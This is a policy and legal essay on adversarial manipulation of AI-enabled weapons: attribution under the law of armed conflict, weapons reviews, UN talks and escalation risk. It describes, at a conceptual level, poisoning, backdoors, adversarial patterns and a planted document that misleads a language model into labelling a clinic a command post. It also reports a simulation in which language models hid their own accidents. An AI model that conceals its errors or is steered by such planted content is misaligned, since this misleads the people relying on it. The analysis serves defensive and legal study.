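The Oslo Manual is a non-binding statement of the law of armed conflict that a group of experts published in 2020. Under its Rule 45, someone who takes over a weapon becomes responsible for its use "in accordance with the degree and the duration of the control exercised". A hacker who seizes an enemy's drone and fires its missiles therefore has all the duties of an attacker until the owner regains control.

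Manipulation gives the adversary only partial control, so the manual considers what the adversary intends and knows. The adversary takes on an attacker's duties if it knowingly directs the weapon at a target, or a type of target, of its choice, or if it intends the weapon to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If it merely foresees that its interference will make the weapon indiscriminate, it may breach the duty of constant care, but the deployer apparently remains the attacker. When both sides contest control of the same weapon, the manual accepts that "responsibility may be impossible to attribute to either".

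William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law who helped write a similar manual on cyber warfare, draws much the same line. He uses the word "parry" for redirecting violence away from its intended object. An adversary that parries a missile does not become the attacker, because it isn't trying to use the missile as its own weapon. It does become the attacker if it chooses the target, or the kind of target, that the missile will hit.

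The Ukrainian drones that strayed into the Baltic states show that responsibility can depend on this distinction even when the damage is the same. If Russian transmitters only pushed a drone away from the port at Ust-Luga, Boothby would presumably call that a parry, and Ukraine would remain the attacker. If Russian operators steered the drone to the Estonian power station whose chimney it damaged, Russia chose the target.

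### Kwik's test

Kwik's test also depends on the adversary's intent and knowledge, but gives more weight to knowledge. An adversary that can foresee violence may become the attacker even if it doesn't want anyone to die. The test gives these results for the aims described earlier.

| Aim | What the adversary wants or knows | Is the adversary the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | Wants to harm the deployer's forces, and may know or suspect that civilians will die too | Yes |
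| Civilian false positive | Wants to harm civilians | Yes, and the attack is unlawful |
| Agnostic false positive | Wants to divert fire, and may know or suspect that it will hit someone | Yes, if the violence is foreseeable |
| False negative | Wants the weapon to hold fire | Usually not, but arguably yes if this seriously impairs the deployer's operations |
| Random drop | Wants errors of any kind, and at most suspects that they will cause harm | It depends on how foreseeable the harm is |

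Beta may lawfully manipulate a gun into firing on Alpha's soldiers if it considers who else is nearby. It might have to wait until few civilians are around before displaying the pattern. If it foresees excessive civilian deaths and goes ahead anyway, its planners may be guilty of a war crime.

Kwik disagrees with the Oslo Manual about agnostic false positives. An adversary might, for example, make a drone swarm detect non-existent tanks in a busy street, hoping only that the drones will waste their ammunition. As Kwik reads the manual, the swarm's owner would remain the attacker, because the adversary foresaw the deaths but didn't intend them. Kwik would give the adversary an attacker's duties. Even a careful deployer often can't detect such manipulation before the weapon fires, so the adversary may be the only one able to consider the people in the street.

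Timing also affects what an adversary can foresee. Someone who poisons a model to make it more aggressive may not know where the deployer will use it a month later. Kwik thinks it unreasonable to expect that person to estimate civilian deaths in operations that may never happen. A backdoor is more likely to count as an attack, because the adversary chooses when and where to display the trigger. Random drop may or may not count as one. A general loss of accuracy has no predictable victims, but if a weapon guards convoys and the fault appears only in towns, the adversary can expect it to shoot some civilians.

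### Turtles, sunglasses and a misled officer

Beta wanted the villagers to die, so under Kwik's test, distributing the turtles was an attack on civilians. Kwik concludes in his Lieber Institute article that Beta violated Additional Protocol I and could perhaps be liable for a war crime. A market vendor who didn't know what the turtles would do would lack the necessary intent.

The answer is less clear if Beta's soldiers wear sunglasses that make an autonomous tank classify them as staff of the Red Cross. The tank holds its fire, and the soldiers walk up and capture it. Kwik doubts that this is perfidy. In his view the rule protects a person's trust, and a machine runs its program without trusting anyone. He thinks the argument for perfidy is stronger if a human operator cancels a strike because the system has identified the soldiers as protected.

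Beta's engineers can see that the tank doesn't fire, but they may not know whether the software has labelled the soldiers "Red Cross" or "bush". That makes it hard to show that they meant to abuse a protected status.

Kwik's reading of perfidy has a serious drawback. The rule exists partly so that soldiers can safely spare people who appear to be protected. If such sunglasses became common, deployers would have a reason to make their weapons ignore the "Red Cross" label, and real medical staff would be in more danger whether or not the trick had deceived a human. Kwik leaves the question open. He also doesn't settle whether making a system detect imaginary civilians on a roof counts as using human shields, though his instinct is that it doesn't, because the trick puts no actual civilian in danger.

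A human decision complicates the test further. Suppose Beta plants a document that causes a language model to describe a clinic as a command post, and an officer approves a strike on the clinic. Beta intended civilians to die, but it only influenced someone who could have refused. Kwik suggests asking whether the officer acted reasonably in following the advice, and whether Beta could foresee that the officer would follow it.

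Courts generally judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time. An officer who made every feasible check might therefore be blameless, while one who had time to look at a photograph of the clinic and didn't would have a weaker defence. Beta's planners could be guilty even if the officer is not, because the statute of the International Criminal Court covers crimes that someone commits through another person, even an innocent one.

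### Can anyone prove what the adversary intended?

A court would rarely have direct evidence of what an adversary knew or wanted, and Boothby concedes that intent is likely to be hard to prove. Kwik would infer intent from the technique. A backdoor gives an adversary such close control over what the weapon does, and when, that the adversary almost certainly wanted the result. This inference is possible only if the weapon survives and someone examines it. The deployer is probably the only party able to examine it, and it has an interest in blaming the enemy.

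Kwik accepts much of this and says his test is mainly for belligerents acting in good faith who want to know their duties in advance. It could help a legal adviser whose commander wants to hang a patterned banner near a block of flats, but it will do little to restrain a group that has already decided to get civilians killed.

Alpha and Beta may also both deny responsibility. Each can say that the other controlled the guns, and then neither has to consider the villagers. Kwik designed his test to prevent this, but it doesn't always give an answer, for instance when intruder drones make a swarm unpredictable to both sides. The test may also favor adversaries who know less, since one who poisons a public dataset without asking who uses it can foresee less than one who plans carefully. Lawyers could instead give both sides an attacker's duties at once. That would protect civilians better in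 principle, though each side might still leave the checking to the other.

It is also hard to explain why using a printed pattern should bring heavier legal duties than using an older trick. Britain's double agents knew that their false reports about the V-1s would get some people killed in place of others, and Kwik uses British deception about bombing as an example of an agnostic false positive. If foreseeable deaths are enough to make a deception an attack, the false reports look like one too, though lawyers disagree about whether the rules on attacks protect a state's own civilians. Kwik's point about undetectable patterns doesn't separate the two cases, because the Germans couldn't detect the lie either. Boothby's approach, which would treat the reports as a parry, is more consistent with the traditional law on ruses but gives less protection to the people under the redirected bombs.

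### What the deployer still owes

Beta's crime would not excuse Alpha, because one side's breach of the law doesn't release the other from its duties. Even if Beta was the attacker, Alpha had to make its guns resistant to manipulation, monitor them and intervene when they endangered civilians. Kwik limits the deployer's responsibility to manipulation it could foresee and identify.

Much depends on whether this means what Alpha actually foresaw or what a careful army in its position would have foreseen. If only actual knowledge counted, an army could protect itself legally by cutting its red-team exercise short. The stricter standard fits better with the duty to take all feasible precautions. Under that standard, Alpha could not claim that the threat from printed patterns was unforeseeable, since researchers had published the turtle experiment years earlier. It could still reasonably argue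 that nobody could have recognised this particular pattern on a toy.

Alpha's defence would get weaker as the shooting went on. The first death might have been unavoidable, but once Alpha's soldiers learned that the guns were killing people who carried toys, they had to stop the guns, whatever the cause.

A deployer that knew about the weakness would be in a much worse legal position. If Alpha's tests had shown that printed patterns could make the guns fire, and Alpha had still placed them beside a market with nobody able to intervene, a court could find Alpha responsible for an indiscriminate attack even though Beta had also attacked the villagers. Alpha might lawfully have used the same guns on an uninhabited stretch of border, or with a person approving every shot.

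### What a weapons review should examine

Lawyers are supposed to find such problems before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States also reviews its weapons, under its own rules. Because reviewers can find that a weapon is unlawful only in some circumstances, they could approve Alpha's gun for the border but not for the town.

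Reviewers normally consider a weapon's expected use, not every way someone might abuse it, such as a soldier deliberately shooting civilians. A deployer would have a weak argument that an enemy's trick is outside the review, because every army expects its enemies to try to defeat its weapons.

Reviewers should know which labels cause the weapon to fire, where its training data and original model came from, and how often a red team made it fire on civilians. They should also know how much access the red team had and how long it tried. They then have to judge whether the limits on area and time would hold if the model failed, and whether anyone could stop the weapon soon enough. The ten-day limit in Hegseth's counter-drone memo starts only when the lawyers have the necessary information. For a weapon that uses a trained model, that information should include the red team's report.

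A legal review approves only the version of a weapon that the reviewers examined. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* uses cyber weapons, which also change over time, as a guide to when a learning system needs a review. Retraining a system should trigger a new legal review, just as it should trigger a new safety review.

### What the UN talks have produced

A new treaty could require all of this, but states have not agreed to negotiate one. They have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

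A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 writing possible elements of an agreement. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also said states should conduct legal reviews, test weapons in realistic simulations, guard against automation bias and make sure they can deactivate a weapon in time. People would have to approve any significant change to a weapon's mission, including any that arose from the weapon's own learning. These measures would all limit the harm from manipulation, but the draft didn't mention hacking, spoofing or an enemy who tries to make the weapon err.

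A later draft, from July 2026, came closer. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments". Traceability would have helped investigators distinguish a triggered incident from a malfunction. Requiring reliability might not have helped, because a gun can work reliably in all weather and still fire at a turtle patterned to be misclassified as a target.

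The group dropped all four terms in early September, when it adopted its final report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames changes demanded by states including Russia and the United States. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, adds that the two delegations also removed a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI. The day before the group finished, its chair acknowledged that some delegations objected to terms with no agreed legal meaning, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The objection is fair for "reliable", but the group could have defined the word instead of deleting it.

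The final report also dropped references to design and development, the stages when an adversary can poison a model and developers can do most to make it robust. It kept the principle that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, a South Korean observer's account, says Ireland and Norway secured an additional sentence stating that people need to decide which measures are necessary to comply with the law, and then carry them out. A lawyer could argue that those measures include protection against known forms of manipulation, but the sentence doesn't mention it.

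The chair explained to the United Nations meeting on September 4 that the text applies to weapons that can select and engage targets on their own, whatever their designers intended. The text therefore excludes software that only proposes targets to an officer. In a later session, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair summarised the whole text and listed measures to reduce risk and ensure accountability, but none aimed specifically at enemy interference.

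In August the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons triggered by people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This might have done more for Alpha's villagers than a rule on robustness. Alpha's sentry guns would have been illegal whether or not Beta used its turtles. An adversary could still try to make a weapon classify a bus as a tank, but could no longer get a villager shot by giving him something that the software labels a rifle.

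In November the convention's parties had to decide what to do with the report. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. Early on November 21 the parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, without committing to make it binding. The expert group will recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

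The negotiators could start from wording their governments have already accepted. Under one of the eleven guiding principles the parties endorsed in 2019, states developing or acquiring these weapons should consider safeguards including "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". But the principle is only that states should consider such safeguards, and using a printed turtle is neither hacking nor, in the usual sense, data spoofing. To cover Beta's attack, the new instrument would have to mention objects and signals that an enemy designs to mislead the weapon, and require states to test against them.

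## Could a triggered incident widen a war?

A triggered incident could widen a war by killing people from a country that isn't fighting, or by provoking one side to attack a target it had so far avoided. Suppose Alpha's sentry guns stand near the border of a neutral country, Gamma, and Beta gets its patterned turtles to Gamma's border guards instead of to villagers. The guns kill nine guards. Gamma's government knows whose guns fired, but not why. Its generals think Alpha did it on purpose, and the cabinet has to choose a response that night, weeks before anyone examines the turtles.

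Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of escalation, according to *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, inadvertent when a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, and accidental when it follows from a mistaken or unauthorised action. The shooting was accidental on Alpha's part, but Beta had planned it. If Gamma then shelled Alpha's positions, it would be escalating deliberately because of a false belief.

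### From a strike to a wider war

Gamma joins the war only if a strike occurs, its cause is in doubt, Gamma believes Alpha meant it, and Gamma responds without waiting for investigators.

The evidence is weakest for the strike itself, since nobody has confirmed a triggered incident.

Doubt about an incident's cause is much easier to document. Kunertova concludes that as military AI systems become more complex, foreign interference becomes difficult to distinguish from ordinary failure. Even after the Kuwaiti shootdowns, which involved two allies, the public went months without a confirmed account of who had fired. Gamma would have less evidence, because Alpha owns the guns and their recordings.

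*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025), a theoretical work on conflict, helps explain how doubt can turn into a belief about intent. It defines mistrust as uncertainty about what a rival wants or can do, misperception as imperfect observation of what the rival did, and misunderstanding as uncertainty about what the rival has observed or how much it trusts you. Gamma misperceives an error as an order, and its mistrust of Alpha makes this seem plausible. Alpha, which knows it gave no order, may then misunderstand Gamma by assuming that Gamma knows this too, and so see Gamma's troops moving towards the border as unprovoked aggression.

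Gamma might retaliate even if it accepted that the shooting was an accident. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts thought an accident that killed American troops deserved retaliation more if it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators. They were also less willing to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had, which might slow a response. But the experts were only answering a survey, and a cabinet would have to live with the consequences of its decision.

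AI advisers might make the problem worse. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of rival states in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and 18 of the games included at least one accidental escalation. The models did not disclose their own accidents, even though the researchers had prompted them to consider doing so, and they treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate. After an accident by Claude, for example, GPT-5.2 noted the "low reliability of immediate signaling" but attributed it to the opponent's character rather than a malfunction. The models had little chance of recognizing accidents when no opponent admitted to one. The result is better evidence about software that leaders might consult than about the leaders themselves.

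Real leaders often hold back after an attack. An essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) notes that an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers in January 2024 without starting a war between the United States and Iran. Iran's large drone and missile attack on Israel that April did not start a full-scale war either. Those attacks were plainly intentional, so the leaders had better grounds for retaliating than Gamma would have. The three countries later went to war, so restraint after one attack doesn't guarantee lasting peace.

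*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a more pessimistic expert, Meserole, who said it would be exceedingly difficult to de-escalate after a military AI accident that looked like aggression. The events of 2024 suggest that this is too strong as a general rule. It may hold where leaders have only minutes to respond, as they might between India and Pakistan. SIPRI notes that missiles reach a neighbour sooner, which increases the pressure to respond to an apparent nuclear attack.

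If doubt, a belief in intent and a hasty response each had a 50% chance of following from the step before, only one strike in eight would lead to a wider war. A crisis would raise all three chances, because a government that already expects an attack is quicker to see one and to retaliate.

### Why Alpha's explanation could backfire

Somebody tampered with Alpha's guns, and Alpha will want to tell Gamma. But Gamma has to consider how often Alpha would make the same claim if it were false. Suppose Gamma's analysts start with the probabilities in the second column below and estimate how likely Alpha would be to blame manipulation in each case.

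| Cause of the shooting | Before any statement | Chance that Alpha would blame manipulation | After Alpha blames manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 80% | 30% | 64% |
| Manipulation | 5% | 90% | 12% |
| Alpha's intent | 15% | 60% | 24% |

Bayes' rule gives the last column. For intent, the calculation is

$$P(\text{intent} \mid \text{claim}) = \frac{0.15 \times 0.60}{0.80 \times 0.30 + 0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.60} = \frac{0.09}{0.375} = 0.24.$$

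Alpha's statement more than doubles the probability of manipulation, but it also raises the probability of a deliberate attack from 15% to 24%. This is because Alpha would need an excuse if it had attacked deliberately, whereas if its guns had simply malfunctioned, it would usually admit it or say nothing. If Gamma's cabinet had decided to retaliate once the probability of a deliberate attack exceeded 20%, Alpha's truthful explanation would cause the retaliation.

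A claim raises the probability of any cause under which it is more likely than average, and the average here is 37.5%. If the other figures stayed the same, Alpha's claim would make Gamma think it less likely that Alpha acted deliberately only if Alpha would make the claim less than about a third of the time after a deliberate act.

The starting probabilities matter even more. The United States had almost no reason to suspect Kuwait of shooting down its jets on purpose. If the probability of intent starts at 0.1% and that of malfunction at 94.9%, the same claim raises the probability of intent to only about 0.2%. An adversary hoping to widen a war would therefore do better to target two countries that already suspect each other.

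Kunertova recommends that NATO keep its red lines unchanged when an attacker claims an "accident" or "loss of control". This denies an easy excuse to attackers who are lying, but it also means that a system's owner can't escape the consequences just by truthfully making the same claim. The owner also needs evidence that would be hard to produce if the attack had been deliberate.

### What the 2026 studies found

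*Adversarial artificial intelligence*, which RAND's European branch published on September 29, 2026, examines how attacks on military AI could affect strategic stability. A companion RAND study, *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force. The British foreign ministry commissioned both studies.

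RAND Europe analysed five scenarios involving attacks on AI in armed forces or critical national infrastructure. It found that a fragile model's normal mistakes are hard to distinguish from a deliberate attack, and that attackers are hard to identify, which can lead to miscalculation and mistrust. As non-state groups gain access to these methods, there will be more possible suspects. Even a belief that British systems are easy to fool could make Britain's defences less credible to enemies and allies. According to RAND Europe, adversarial AI may also shift the balance in favour of attackers.

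The team also warned that an attack on a conventional system could accidentally affect nuclear command, because the two sometimes share equipment. SIPRI gives the example of American early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. An adversary that attacked them only to blind a conventional missile defence might convince Washington that a nuclear strike was coming.

Kunertova seems less worried in her study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. She found no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability and concluded that using AI in an attack neither raises nor lowers the threshold for nuclear war. She reviewed public documents, interviewed experts and held a closed workshop in Washington, then developed future scenarios. NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist funded the work.

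The workshop participants imagined a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region and ranked seven possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. They generally preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They thought a nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics was the least likely response and the most escalatory. They cared about the target, the damage and the number of casualties, not whether the attacker had used AI.

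Neither the scenarios nor the workshop can show how often an incident would lead to escalation, because scenarios describe how events could unfold and a workshop records what its participants think. Kunertova's participants were also responding to an obvious attack, whereas Gamma's cabinet would first have to work out whether anyone had attacked it.

The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, since a familiar weakness can still be dangerous. Kunertova also expects AI's speed and opacity to make misperception more likely, and thinks interference with systems a force depends on may justify a stronger response than an ordinary cyberattack would. The studies differ more in emphasis. RAND Europe wants governments to treat these attacks as a threat to strategic stability, with agreed responses and ways to communicate with rivals, while Kunertova puts more weight on training people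 and rehearsing backup systems.

If Kunertova's participants are right, the nine deaths would matter far more to Gamma than the software in the gun. The incident would then be about as dangerous as any other border shooting that killed nine people, except that the doubt about its cause might last longer. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's respondents did judge an accident to be worse when AI was involved, and an experiment is better evidence on this point than a workshop ranking. But many deadly border incidents have not led to war.

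### Catalytic war

In a catalytic war, a third party provokes two others into fighting each other while staying unharmed. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction without being used up. During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small nuclear power would deliberately start a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but no such war ever happened. *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) was published in the year of the Cuban missile crisis.

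*‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) argues that AI makes such a war more plausible. A group that can't build a nuclear weapon might find it easier to trick two nuclear powers into using theirs. Johnson's summary of the article, published by the Modern War Institute as *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, begins with a real episode from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, and Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious.

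Johnson then imagines three ways to do this on purpose. An attacker could deceive two states at once, so that each blames the other. It could flood the internet with fake satellite images of one state moving its nuclear missile launchers. Or it could feed one state's AI-assisted intelligence system a fake leaked video of the other's commanders planning a first strike. He argues that in a crisis, leaders who expect the worst are less likely to check carefully where such information came from.

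These scenarios mislead people without anyone making a weapon fire at the wrong target. *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) describes a related danger, in which an adversary could manipulate AI surveillance systems that inform nuclear command and create a false impression of an imminent attack. A triggered incident would kill real people, so a government couldn't dismiss it as it can a fake video, but it would also be harder to arrange.

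The simplest objection is that the Cold War offered decades of crises in which to start a catalytic war, yet none occurred. Johnson acknowledges that many people consider the idea unworkable. He also thinks a cyberattack on nuclear early-warning systems would probably be beyond less sophisticated groups, although he expects AI to make such an attack easier.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* raises a different objection, that leaders won't hand such a decision to AI. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time", so an elected leader who proposed trusting it with nuclear war could expect to lose office. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to doubt that software will launch a nuclear attack by itself, but a weaker answer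 to Johnson, whose scenarios all depend on deceiving the person who decides.

A more serious difficulty for the third party is that its victims can talk to each other. Alpha has a strong reason to search for Beta's turtles, because finding them would clear its name, and Gamma wants to know who really killed its guards. If they compare evidence, Beta may end up with two enemies instead of none. Johnson accepts that private diplomacy could expose a deception in time.

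A catalytic attack is most likely to succeed when two states are already close to fighting and barely communicating. Johnson's example is the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, when cross-border terrorism and a territorial dispute had brought two nuclear powers into confrontation. Even in that crisis, an attack would have been much more likely to lead to a few days of shelling than to nuclear war.

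### What could slow a crisis down

Confidence-building measures are steps that reduce ambiguity and mistrust between states or prevent escalation. *AI and International Security*, Puscas's report for the UN's disarmament research institute, gives past examples such as exchanging information, verifying what the other side does and limiting military activity. The measures that would help most with a triggered incident have precedents in other fields, but states have accepted little that applies directly to AI weapons.

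| Measure | What it needs | What states have accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved logs | A recording that survives, and proof that nobody has altered it | No general duty to share a weapon's logs with a rival |
| Shared investigation | Access to the site, the weapon and its model | Joint investigation of civil air accidents, but not of military ones |
| Hotline | Someone with authority who answers | Several, including one between Washington and Moscow since 1963 |
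| Agreement not to manipulate certain systems | A list of protected systems and a way to detect cheating | Past promises not to interfere with verification satellites, but nothing specific to AI |

Logs could provide the evidence that Alpha's statement lacks. Suppose Alpha releases a recording of a guard holding a turtle, along with a test in which the gun's model labels the turtle "rifle". Gamma's analysts think such evidence would appear 90% of the time after real manipulation and 2% of the time after a plain malfunction, and that a guilty Alpha could forge it 10% of the time. After Alpha's statement, they put the probability of manipulation at 12% and the probability of intent at 24%. The recording and test raise the first to about 75% and lower the second to 17%.

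If Gamma's engineers can examine the gun and run the test themselves, forgery becomes much harder. Reducing the chance of forgery from 10% to 1% would lower the probability of intent to about 2%. In this example, a shared investigation would reassure Gamma far more than a recording that Alpha releases alone.

Alpha could also take steps before an incident to make its logs harder to forge. Each hour, its guns could send a neutral country a digital fingerprint of their logs, a short code that software calculates from the file. The fingerprint doesn't reveal what the logs contain, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them. A match would show that Alpha hadn't rewritten the logs after the shooting, though not that they were accurate to begin with.

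The main obstacle is secrecy, because if Alpha let Gamma test the model, it would also help Gamma learn how to fool it. Kunertova advises NATO to keep adversaries from learning how its sensitive AI systems work, while remaining able to tell interference from failure. An army that follows this advice may know what happened and still be unable to convince anyone else. Neutral investigators could run the model in a sealed facility and report only the result, but both sides would have to trust them. States have been reluctant to accept even weaker commitments, and in September 2026 they dropped a call for traceable weapons from their UN text.

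Civil aviation shows that rival countries can investigate an incident together. When an airliner crashes, the country where it came down normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may take part. The international convention governing these investigations doesn't cover military aircraft, and investigators would find it harder to work on a border where fighting continues than at most crash sites.

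A hotline is quicker, but it makes Alpha's claim no more believable than a press release would. Alpha would do better to use the call to announce that it has switched off every gun on the border. Gamma could partly verify this, and Alpha would be reluctant to switch off the guns if it were planning an invasion. Beta may have wanted the guns off all along, but losing them for a week would harm Alpha less than a second war.

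A crisis hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. RAND Europe recommends that governments set up channels with rivals and agree on red lines and possible responses before a crisis. Kunertova wants NATO to agree in advance what would trigger a response and to delegate authority for cases where time is short. That would prevent paralysis during a real attack, but after a triggered incident it could remove the pause in which someone might discover that an AI system had been fooled.

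The closest precedent for a warning about interference is a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each promised to notify the other immediately of certain unexplained nuclear incidents, and of signs of interference with its missile-warning systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. States could extend the same promise to AI that helps to detect attacks. The notification would arrive before anyone had been killed, when the sender had less need of an excuse.

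States could go further and agree not to manipulate such systems. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means that each used to check the other's compliance. Both benefited, because a blinded rival might assume the worst. The same reasoning applies to early-warning and nuclear command systems. It hardly applies to sentry guns, because few armies would give up a lawful way to fool an enemy's weapons.

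Even a narrow ban would be hard to enforce. A satellite is a distinct object, while a poisoned dataset may have passed through many hands before anyone notices a problem. Where nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, the parties would also have to decide how much of the conventional network the ban protects. Johnson points out that a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command would do little to stop non-state groups or groups that a state secretly sponsors.

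According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they intend to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control. Human control would prevent software from launching a missile by itself, but an adversary could still deceive the person in charge.
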